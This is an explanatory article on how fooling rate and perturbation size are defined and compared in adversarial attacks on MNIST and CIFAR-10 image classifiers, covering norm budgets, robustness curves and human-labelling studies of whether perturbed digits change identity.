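# Fooling rate against perturbation size in adversarial image attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

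## How fooling rate and perturbation size are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-studied case is image classification. A classifier, usually a neural network, takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. An attacker adds a faint pattern, called the perturbation, that changes the prediction, for example from "four" to "nine", although a person still sees a four. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces such attacks back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by making a few well-chosen changes to the text. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks fail on image changes too small for people to see.

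The strength of an attack depends on both its fooling rate, or how often it succeeds, and its perturbation size, or how much it changes the image. If large enough changes are allowed, an attacker can always succeed by replacing the image with a picture of something else. Both quantities have several definitions, so figures from different papers often cannot be compared without checking which definitions each paper uses.

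Most of the experiments use two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so one image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each set reserves 10,000 images for testing. The values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255, as Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) do in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1. One grey level on the original scale is then about 0.004.

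### The size of a perturbation

Write x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one and r = x′ − x for the perturbation, a list of n numbers. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- L0 = the number of entries of r that are not zero
- L1 = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|
- L2 = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)
- L-infinity = the largest of |r₁|, …, |rₙ|

The last three are L-p norms, (|r₁|ᵖ + … + |rₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change doesn't change the count, but the literature treats it as one. The choice of measure affects how an attack tends to look. Biggio and Roli describe L2 and L-infinity attacks as slight changes to all pixels, which look like an indistinct blur, and L1 attacks as strong changes to a few pixels, which look like scattered salt and pepper.

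A limit in one norm implies a limit in the others. If an attack's budget, the largest perturbation it may use, is ε in L-infinity, then no value may move by more than ε, and an image with n values can change by at most ε√n in L2 and εn in L1. On MNIST √784 is 28, so an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows up to 8.4 in L2 and 235 in L1. On CIFAR-10 √3,072 is about 55.4, so the customary budget of 8/255, or 0.031, allows up to 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1. Actual perturbations often stay below these limits because values must remain between 0 and 1, so a black background pixel can only get brighter.

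The conversion is much looser in the other direction. An L2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly, changes every value by 0.018, or between four and five grey levels. The same budget also allows a single value to change from black to full brightness. A defence that holds within an L-infinity budget therefore also holds against small enough L2 perturbations, but an L2 limit alone does little to restrict the largest change to any one pixel.

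Some papers report perturbation size relative to the size of the image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides the L2 norm of the perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averages the result over the test set. Its figure of 0.2 for a small MNIST network means that the perturbation's L2 norm was, on average, a fifth of the image's. This figure can't be converted exactly to a plain L2 norm without knowing how bright the images were.

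Preprocessing makes perturbation sizes even harder to compare. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an error rate of 87.15% for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, with a footnote explaining that preprocessing left the data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An ε of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, rather than a tenth of the brightness range. Raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the perturbation size is very roughly equivalent to 0.05 on that scale. The paper's MNIST figures need no conversion.

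### What counts as a success

"Fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" can each mean more than one thing. Let C(x) be the label the classifier assigns to image x, and y the true label.

The loosest definition counts an image as fooled whenever the classifier's answer changes, C(x′) ≠ C(x). *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which tests single perturbations on whole sets of images, reports the share of images fooled in this sense as the fooling ratio. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the same criterion as two conditions: the norm stays within a limit, and the probability of a changed answer is at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Because this definition doesn't use the true label, an image that the classifier had wrong and now gets right also counts as fooled.

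*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) defines the fooling ratio as the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines the success rate of an untargeted attack, one that may produce any wrong label, in the same way. It divides by M, which counts only the images classified correctly before the attack.

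Goodfellow and colleagues report the error rate over all attacked test images. This rate is one minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes the mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label, so its success rate is calculated separately. For each CIFAR-10 image, Dong and colleagues pick a target at random from the nine wrong classes. Their targeted success rate is the fraction of all N images that the classifier assigns to the target class after the attack, including images it misclassified beforehand. Their untargeted success rate has a different denominator. In a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly, so readers have to check each paper.

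The choice of which images to count matters most for classifiers that were inaccurate to begin with. Dong and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 with BIM, the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's loss rises fastest). PGD-AT, a network trained on attacked images, fell from 87.3% accuracy to 48.3%. Convex, a network built to carry a provable guarantee within a smaller budget, fell from 66.3% to 34.3%. Over all images, the error rates are 51.7% for PGD-AT and 65.7% for Convex, a gap of fourteen points. Over only the images each network first classified correctly, the attack's success rates are 44.7% and 48.3%, assuming it corrected no earlier mistakes. Most of the fourteen-point gap therefore came from Convex being less accurate before the attack.

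When a classifier may decline to answer, the fooling rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Sotgiu and colleagues, who study a defence of this kind, count a refusal as an error when there is no perturbation, but as a correct response once the perturbation budget is above zero. This is reasonable, since the defence is meant to refuse doctored images, but it means that the first point of their curve measures something different from all the others.

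### Fixed budgets and minimum distances

Attack algorithms come in two kinds. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging image within it:

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where J is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error at all:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) ≠ y.

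Dong and colleagues call the perturbations from fixed-budget attacks "constrained" and those from minimum-norm attacks "optimized". The natural summary is a success rate at ε for a fixed-budget attack and an average or median distance for a minimum-norm attack.

Biggio and Roli think that the field has focused too much on minimum distances. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and trace it to early work on deep networks, which used the smallest harmful change to study how sensitive the networks were. An attacker trying to get past a system has no reason to stop just over the decision boundary, and will use whatever perturbation is allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli therefore prefer attacks that maximise confidence within a limit for security assessments. This seems right for security, but minimum distances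 have a practical advantage for measurement because they can still differ between networks when success rates have saturated. In the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, BIM reduced both an undefended network and a weakly defended one to 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, while the median distances were 0.002 and 0.001.

Neither problem can be solved exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so every attack approximates. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the accuracy left after an attack is an upper bound on the accuracy left after the best possible attack. These bounds can be loose. In tests by Dong and colleagues on the same undefended network, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needed a median L-infinity change of 0.005, more than twice the 0.002 that BIM needed. A change of 0.002 is about half a grey level, which is less than an ordinary image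 file can record. Against PGD-AT, the medians were 0.039 for FGSM and 0.030 for BIM.

### From distances to a curve

Once an attack has found a minimum distance for each image, the success rate at every budget can be calculated without running the attack again. For example, if a classifier already gets one of ten images wrong, a minimum-norm attack might find distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 for the other nine. An attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly those images whose distance is no larger than ε, so sorting the distances and counting those up to ε gives the number of successes at any budget.

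| Budget | Images newly fooled, of 9 | Success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 11% | 80% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 5 | 56% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 6 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 78% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 89% | 10% |
| 0.35 | 9 | 100% | 0% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the robustness-perturbation curve. At a budget of 0.10, the attack has fooled 6 of the 9 images that were classified correctly before the attack, or 67%. Over all ten images, accuracy under attack is 30% and the error rate is 70%. The share of changed answers is 60% or 70%, depending on whether the attack also changes the answer for the image that was wrong from the start. The success rate of the same attack on the same classifier at this budget can therefore be reported as 60, 67 or 70%.

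The nine distances have a median of 0.08 and a mean of 0.114, which is higher because of the one image at 0.35. Counting the image that was already misclassified as a distance of zero lowers the median to 0.065. When such zeros are included, the median over all images is the perturbation size at which accuracy under attack falls to 50%. The PGD-AT figures are consistent with this. The median distance for BIM was 0.030 over all samples, and accuracy was 48.3% at the slightly larger budget of 0.031.

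Fixed-budget attacks take more computation to produce the curve, since the simplest method is to run the attack again at each budget. Carlini and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both suggest a binary search for each image instead, which halves the budget if the attack succeeds, raises it if the attack fails, and closes in on the smallest ε that works. The search relies on an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeding at all larger ones, which is not guaranteed for an attack that takes a single long step.

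Biggio and Roli call a plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve. Strength can also be the number of poisoned points an attacker adds to the training data. They show why the curve is needed with two hypothetical classifiers. Someone comparing only accuracy on clean images would choose the first, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack strengthens and soon drops below the second's. Their real example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, trained to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergents. A defence that rejected images unlike any in the training data lowered accuracy somewhat when there was no attack, helped against small L2 perturbations, and stopped working against larger ones, so a test at one small perturbation size would have shown only the benefit.

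Curves can also cross between two positive budgets. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-AT and TRADES, two networks trained on attacked images with a budget of 8/255. Under white-box attacks, where the attacker can read the network's parameters, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15. This crossing does not show in the usual single figures, which both favour TRADES. Its accuracy under BIM at 8/255 was 56.8%, compared with 48.3% for PGD-AT, and its median distance was 0.037, compared with 0.030. Since 0.15 is nearly five times the training budget, the crossing does not matter to a reader who cares only about 8/255. But the results then support only the claim that TRADES is better at 8/255, not the broader claim that it is more robust.

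The same benchmark includes a second curve, which plots accuracy against attack effort at a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.0 for L2. Effort is the number of iterations or, for a black-box attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs, the number of queries. If one classifier reaches zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100, their worst-case accuracy is equal, and only this curve shows that the second took more iterations to fool.

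### How far the curve has to run

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to extend the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on 100% of images. With no limit on the perturbation, any attack can succeed, if only by changing the image into one from another class, so a curve that levels off above zero accuracy indicates a fault in the attack. Sotgiu and colleagues follow this rule in their L2 curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compare defences by breakdown point, the perturbation size at which each finally fails.

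Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM never fooled every image, however large they made ε. They therefore compared it with other attacks using the smallest ε at which it fooled 90% of the images. FGSM's failure to fool the remaining 10% does not show that those images are robust.

The range of perturbation sizes that a plot must cover differs a good deal between datasets. Balda and colleagues give the L-infinity budget at which DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, fools more than 99% of the images that an undefended network had classified correctly: 0.076 and 0.164 for two MNIST networks, and 0.018 and 0.010 for two CIFAR-10 networks. Budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 exceed these values, so every competent attack would score close to 100% on these networks.

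For attacks with no limit on perturbation size, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the mean or median distortion instead of the success rate, which should always be 100% and is therefore uninformative. An author who still wants a rate can set a threshold, state it, and count every larger perturbation as a failure. The result corresponds to one row of the table above.

Several of their other checks need nothing but the curve:

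- Success must never fall as the budget grows, because the larger budget contains every perturbation that the smaller one allowed.
- At an L-infinity budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing there, which means about 10% accuracy on ten classes.
- On MNIST the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, and a paper that claims a larger median distance must be mistaken.

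On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 norm of up to 8.4, which is almost the distance between an image of one digit and a real image of a different one. Images perturbed this much usually stay legible because the perturbation does not move them toward another digit, but the norm alone does not guarantee legibility.

When researchers run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend calculating the success rate image by image, counting an image as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Researchers more commonly calculate a rate for each attack and report the highest. But if two attacks each fool 60% of the images, their combined rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. In practice, they say, the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined rate, so the correction tends to be small. It takes no extra effort, though, and it prevents the uninformative conclusion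 that defence A is better against attack X and defence B against attack Y.

### Why the distances are so small

For a linear classifier the minimum distance has an exact formula, and the formula shows why such slight changes are enough. Take two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and the sign of the score decides the class. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. To bring the score to zero, where the answer flips, r must satisfy w·r = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of given size can do:

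|w·r| ≤ ‖r‖ₚ ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Put the two together and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has norm

‖r‖ₚ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q,

the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. In each case a perturbation exists that attains the bound. For L-infinity it moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. For L2 it goes straight to the boundary along the direction of w, as r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂². For L1 it puts the entire change on the value with the largest weight.

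Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their attack on this formula and multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, so that the image ends up just across the boundary instead of on it. When there are more than two classes, they compute the distance to the boundary between the current class and every other class, using the gap between the two classes' scores and the difference between their weight vectors, and take the smallest distance.

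Suppose an MNIST image has a score of 3.92 and all 784 weights have size 0.1. The L1 norm of the weights is 78.4, the L2 norm is 2.8 and the L-infinity norm is 0.1. The minimum perturbation is therefore 0.05 in L-infinity, 1.4 in L2 and 39.2 in L1. Because the weights are equal in size, changing every pixel by 0.05 reaches all three minima. When the weights differ in size, the three minima require different perturbations. If one weight is 1.0 instead of 0.1, the minimum falls only slightly in L-infinity (to 0.049) and L2 (to 1.32), but in L1 it falls to 3.92, with the whole change on one pixel. A pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot change by 3.92, so the formula then gives only a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs.

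A change of 0.05 per pixel is enough because all 784 changes push the score in the same direction. More generally, Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have average size m, changing each of n values by ε can shift the score by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many values there are, while the shift grows in proportion to n. With 3,072 weights of size 0.1, as for a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.013 per value, a little over three grey levels, would be enough to cancel the same score of 3.92.

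Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its contributions mostly cancel. If each of the 784 values moves by 0.05 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.14, compared with 3.92 for the aligned perturbation. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter aligned perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case with logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens. The classifier mislabeled 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25. The worst-case perturbation is just the signs of the weights, and a human observer sees no connection between it and threes or sevens.

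They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. It examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. However, crossing many pieces does not by itself prove that the slope changes much along the line, so the finding is stronger evidence against exact linearity than against approximate linearity.

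Balda and colleagues applied the approximate version of the formula to four networks, using the gradient at each image in place of the weights. They compared the average estimate with the size of the perturbations that DeepFool found, both measured as a fraction of the image's largest pixel value. On MNIST the estimate was close to DeepFool's result, at 0.034 against 0.036 for a fully connected network and 0.061 against 0.077 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was a third of DeepFool's result, at 0.004 against 0.012 and 0.002 against 0.006 for the two networks.

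## Why attacks are held to a small norm

Most researchers allow an L-infinity change of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.3 is plainly visible, and both limits seem to rest mostly on precedent. A fooling rate is only meaningful if the original labels are still correct for images changed within these limits. This is probably true at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At 0.3 on MNIST, it is false for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the digits, although finding this took a deliberate search.

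### Where the budgets came from

Szegedy and colleagues did not use a budget in their 2013 paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would fool the network. As Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, the method minimises

λ‖x′ − x‖₂² + ℓ(x′)

over all valid images x′, where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward an error and λ sets the price of distance. The search aimed for a small norm, but nothing stopped it from ending at a large one.

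Goodfellow and colleagues began using the norm as a limit on perturbation size in 2014, and chose the L-infinity norm. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), they chose it because digital devices round their measurements and so don't register changes below a certain size. The same paper calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because how visible a perturbation is also depends on how many pixels change.

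The rounding argument can only justify limits below half a grey level, or about 0.002. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used 0.25 on MNIST, or about 64 grey levels. Rounding is a reason to measure the largest change to any one value, but it doesn't justify a limit of 0.25 or 0.3.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) trained networks on attacked images with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and their work made these figures standard. Their networks were among the hardest to fool at the time, so anyone comparing a new defence with them had a reason to use the same budgets. Researchers also reused earlier budgets on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) chose 16/255 because other leading defences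 had used it.

A rough perceptual argument supports giving MNIST almost ten times the perturbation budget of CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. MNIST digits are nearly white strokes on a nearly black background. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so the stroke still stands out. Photographs have much less contrast, so smaller changes can obscure what they show.

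This is far from a measured threshold. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) looked for a published L2 limit below which people fail to notice a change. They found none and set their own by experiment.

### The case for a small norm

The main advantage of a small norm is that people don't have to label the attacked images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) starts from the broadest definition, in which an attack succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the label people would give the attacked image. Under that definition, a curve over 10,000 test images at ten perturbation budgets would take 100,000 human judgements for one attack on one classifier. If the perturbation is small enough, the experimenter can assume that the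 true label is unchanged and have a program count the errors.

The limit is also easy to enforce. For L-infinity, the attacker moves each value x′ᵢ to the nearest point between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε), which takes almost no computation. Cornelius and colleagues say they measured strength in L-infinity because it is easy to understand.

L-infinity may also preserve labels better than the other norms. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s. In one pair, a 7 and a 9 were only 19.9 apart in L1, but 0.996 apart in L-infinity. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L1 norm of 78.4, so an L1 budget that allows this faint change also allows the 7 to become the 9. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the faint change but not the change of digit. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 do better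 in other examples.

Common perturbation budgets allow reproducible comparison across attacks and models. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) still give this as the benefit of the convention.

A norm limit also makes it possible to prove that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image. If every pixel stays within ε of its original value, one can calculate the range of each value in the network's first layer, use those ranges to bound the second layer, and continue up to the class scores. The image is safe if the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class. For a linear classifier, the exact formula for the minimum distance already gives this guarantee. There is no comparable calculation for a limit based on appearance, such as "still looks like a cat".

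Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness to attacks where proofs are available, but note that a proof covers only the particular images tested and that the network usually has to be designed to allow it. They add that defences without proofs often have far higher estimated robustness.

Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to run worst-case tests even when no attacker exists. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures directly and needs a limit on where it may search.

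However, robustness within a norm limit can be hard to measure even when the limit is easy to enforce. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that computing exact robustness within a norm is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. The paper counts 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. The norm made those claims precise enough to refute, but it did not stop researchers from publishing them.

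### Grey images and thresholds on MNIST

An L-infinity budget must stay below 0.5 to be useful. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, because no pixel value is further than 0.5 from middle grey. A classifier can then do no better than give every image the most common label. Its accuracy would be 10% on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images in each class, and 11.35% on MNIST, where 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

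The same reasoning applies to any two images a and b that have different labels and for which ‖a − b‖∞ is at most 2ε. The attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and the classifier must get at least one wrong. This covers every pair of differently labeled images when ε is 0.5, but only those at most 0.6 apart when ε is 0.3. The seven and nine above are 0.996 apart, so they are not covered at 0.3. The halfway argument therefore does not rule out high accuracy at 0.3.

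But high accuracy at 0.3 can come from a trick that works only on nearly black-and-white images like MNIST's. Schott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, pointed out how much simple thresholding achieves. Suppose the classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, but the threshold returns it to black. Only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and in MNIST images these are mostly the soft edges of the strokes. At a budget of 0.4 the range widens to 0.1–0.9, and at 0.5 the protection disappears. CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range, so thresholding would destroy much of the picture, and the attacker could still push many pixels across the threshold.

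Two classifiers by Schott and colleagues show how much thresholding can help against an L-infinity attack. ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, picks the digit class whose generative model can best reproduce the image. Binary-ABS does the same after thresholding the image. In figures collected by Tramèr and colleagues, ABS kept 8% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.3, and Binary-ABS kept 77%.

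Robustness to L-infinity attacks may not carry over to larger budgets or other norms. The MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 kept 92% accuracy at that budget, but only 7% at 0.4 and 0% against an attack that could change 25 pixels by any amount. The 92% is valid for that norm and budget, but L-infinity perturbations are unusually easy to resist on MNIST.

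### Changes that alter the digit

Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption that labels stay the same within the budget. They looked for "invariance adversarial examples", which are images within ε of the original that people assign to a different class while the classifier's answer stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not people's.

The researchers drew 100 digits at random from the MNIST test set. For the L-infinity attack, they gave each image a different target digit, such as a seven or a four for an image of a one. They took training images of the target digit, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and sheared and resized them. They then picked the version closest to the original and moved each pixel of the original toward it as far as the norm limit allowed. This process didn't use a classifier, so they could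 test every classifier on the same images. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the norm limit.

Forty people labelled the results. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An altered image counted as changed if at least 70% of the labellers gave it the same new label. Everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

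| L-infinity budget | Label changed, automated search | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A similar L0 attack changed the label of 55% of the images, and its successful examples altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The automated search was clearly weak at 0.4, where a person with an editor did more than twice as well. At 0.3 the person did only slightly better. This suggests that 0.3 is close to the size at which many MNIST digits can be changed enough for people to read them differently, though the samples are small. A classifier that agreed with people about every image would change its answer on the 21% of digits that the program altered at 0.3. Scored against the original labels, as is usual, it could therefore get at most 79% under an attack that used these images.

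The next table covers only images whose label people changed, and gives the share on which each classifier agreed with the new label. The last two columns give accuracy against the original labels under ordinary L-infinity attacks.

| Classifier | Agrees with people, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.4 | Accuracy under attack, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
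| ABS | 14% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Trained on attacks at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 92% | 7% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 77% | 60% |

The two classifiers with the best conventional scores agreed least with people. Defences made this weakness worse but did not create it, since the undefended network was also wrong on two thirds of the altered digits at 0.3. The percentages at 0.3 are based on few images, because only about a fifth of the digits changed label at that size.

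One network had been proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels on only 63% of them, and on the handmade images it matched only 12%. People had changed their labels on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same. The proof is mathematically correct, but the budget it covers includes many images for which the certified label is wrong.

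Choosing a smaller training budget does not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the budget rose. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under an ordinary attack at 0.3, so it gained little protection beyond its own budget, yet it still did worse than an undefended network on altered digits at 0.3 and above. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

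This over-robustness does not lower accuracy on the ordinary MNIST test set because the digits are centred and straightened, so features that have little to do with a digit's identity can still predict its label. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. Although this number does not define an eight, it is a fairly good sign of one in MNIST, and noise of 0.4 barely changes it.

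They formalise the idea with a toy problem. The true class z is +1 or −1. One feature equals z/2 and determines the label. A second feature almost always equals z in the cleaned-up data, but is only weakly related to z in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature gives the same answer under any L-infinity change of up to 0.99. A change above 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature, and with it the true label. The classifier therefore looks almost perfectly robust on the cleaned-up data, but is wrong whenever the attacker reverses the true label.

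In principle, the problem could be solved with a distance that, for any image x, places every image of the same class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since one could then store a single example per class and assign each new image to the class of the nearest example. A perfect general-purpose replacement for the L-p norms is therefore unlikely, although a better approximation might be found.

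For CIFAR-10, they are concerned about defences that aim at perturbations of 32/255, four times the usual limit of 8/255, where other researchers have blended images of one class into another. They give no examples at 8/255.

### Closeness in norm and likeness to the eye

A norm limit is often taken to support the claim that images which look alike must be close in norm. Sharif and colleagues use slight rotations and shifts to show that this is false. In two such examples on CIFAR-10, a network labels a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87. A person would say the picture had been moved slightly, but any customary norm budget excludes these images.

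The other claim is that images close in norm must look alike. Sharif and colleagues tested it on 399 people in the United States, divided into groups that saw original images, ordinary adversarial images, or images designed to mislead people as well as the network. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. No one saw two versions of the same image, so a difference in accuracy between groups meant that the content had become harder to recognise. The attacks targeted the networks that Madry and colleagues had published.

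| Dataset and size of change | Human accuracy, originals | Ordinary adversarial images | Images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, about 4.5–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is on MNIST, where a team member redrew digits in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels on average, and the participants' majority vote was wrong on every one. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made two kinds of image within the same norm limit, one more similar to the original and one less similar, as measured by SSIM, a score based on image structure.

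These experiments show that a perturbation within a norm limit can still change the label people give an image, but the limits used on CIFAR-10 were large. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is six times the 1.0 that Dong and colleagues used in their benchmark. At 0.1, even the ordinary adversarial images lowered human accuracy by 12 points. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people, though attacks might then fail against the network too. Their results are strong evidence that an L-infinity limit of 0.1 is too large for CIFAR-10, but weak evidence that 8/255 is.

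A perturbation's norm can also be a poor guide to its visibility when the label is not in doubt. Cornelius and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs, one of an alp and one of a koala, each with a perturbation of 16/255. The perturbation is easy to see on the alp but not on the koala, even though the alp's has the smaller L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues explain that textured areas and edges can hide a lot of noise, while noise in flat areas such as sky is immediately visible.

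*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on when people just notice a change to an image. None of the measures tested matched human judgement. The L-p norm with p = 3 came closest, but left a good deal of the variation unexplained. SSIM also fails in some cases. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36, out of a maximum of 1, for a pair of images that differed by a slight rotation, but 0.95 for two portraits in which they had swapped the faces. They recommend that researchers also test images on people, which is necessary for attacks with no norm limit.

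The objection that L-p closeness differs from perceptual similarity is no longer controversial. Shirian and colleagues (2026) take it as given and note that two perturbations with equal L1 norms can have very different shapes.

### Real attackers and the minimum test

Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers have reason to keep their changes small. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a changed image that people cannot distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. They easily found attackers with more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

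Defence papers often use the example of faint markings that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They accept that a less noticeable attack can help, because the attacker may escape blame or go undetected for longer. But an attacker who merely prefers subtlety will use a larger change when a small one fails, and under the standard test that attacker counts as defeated. They direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

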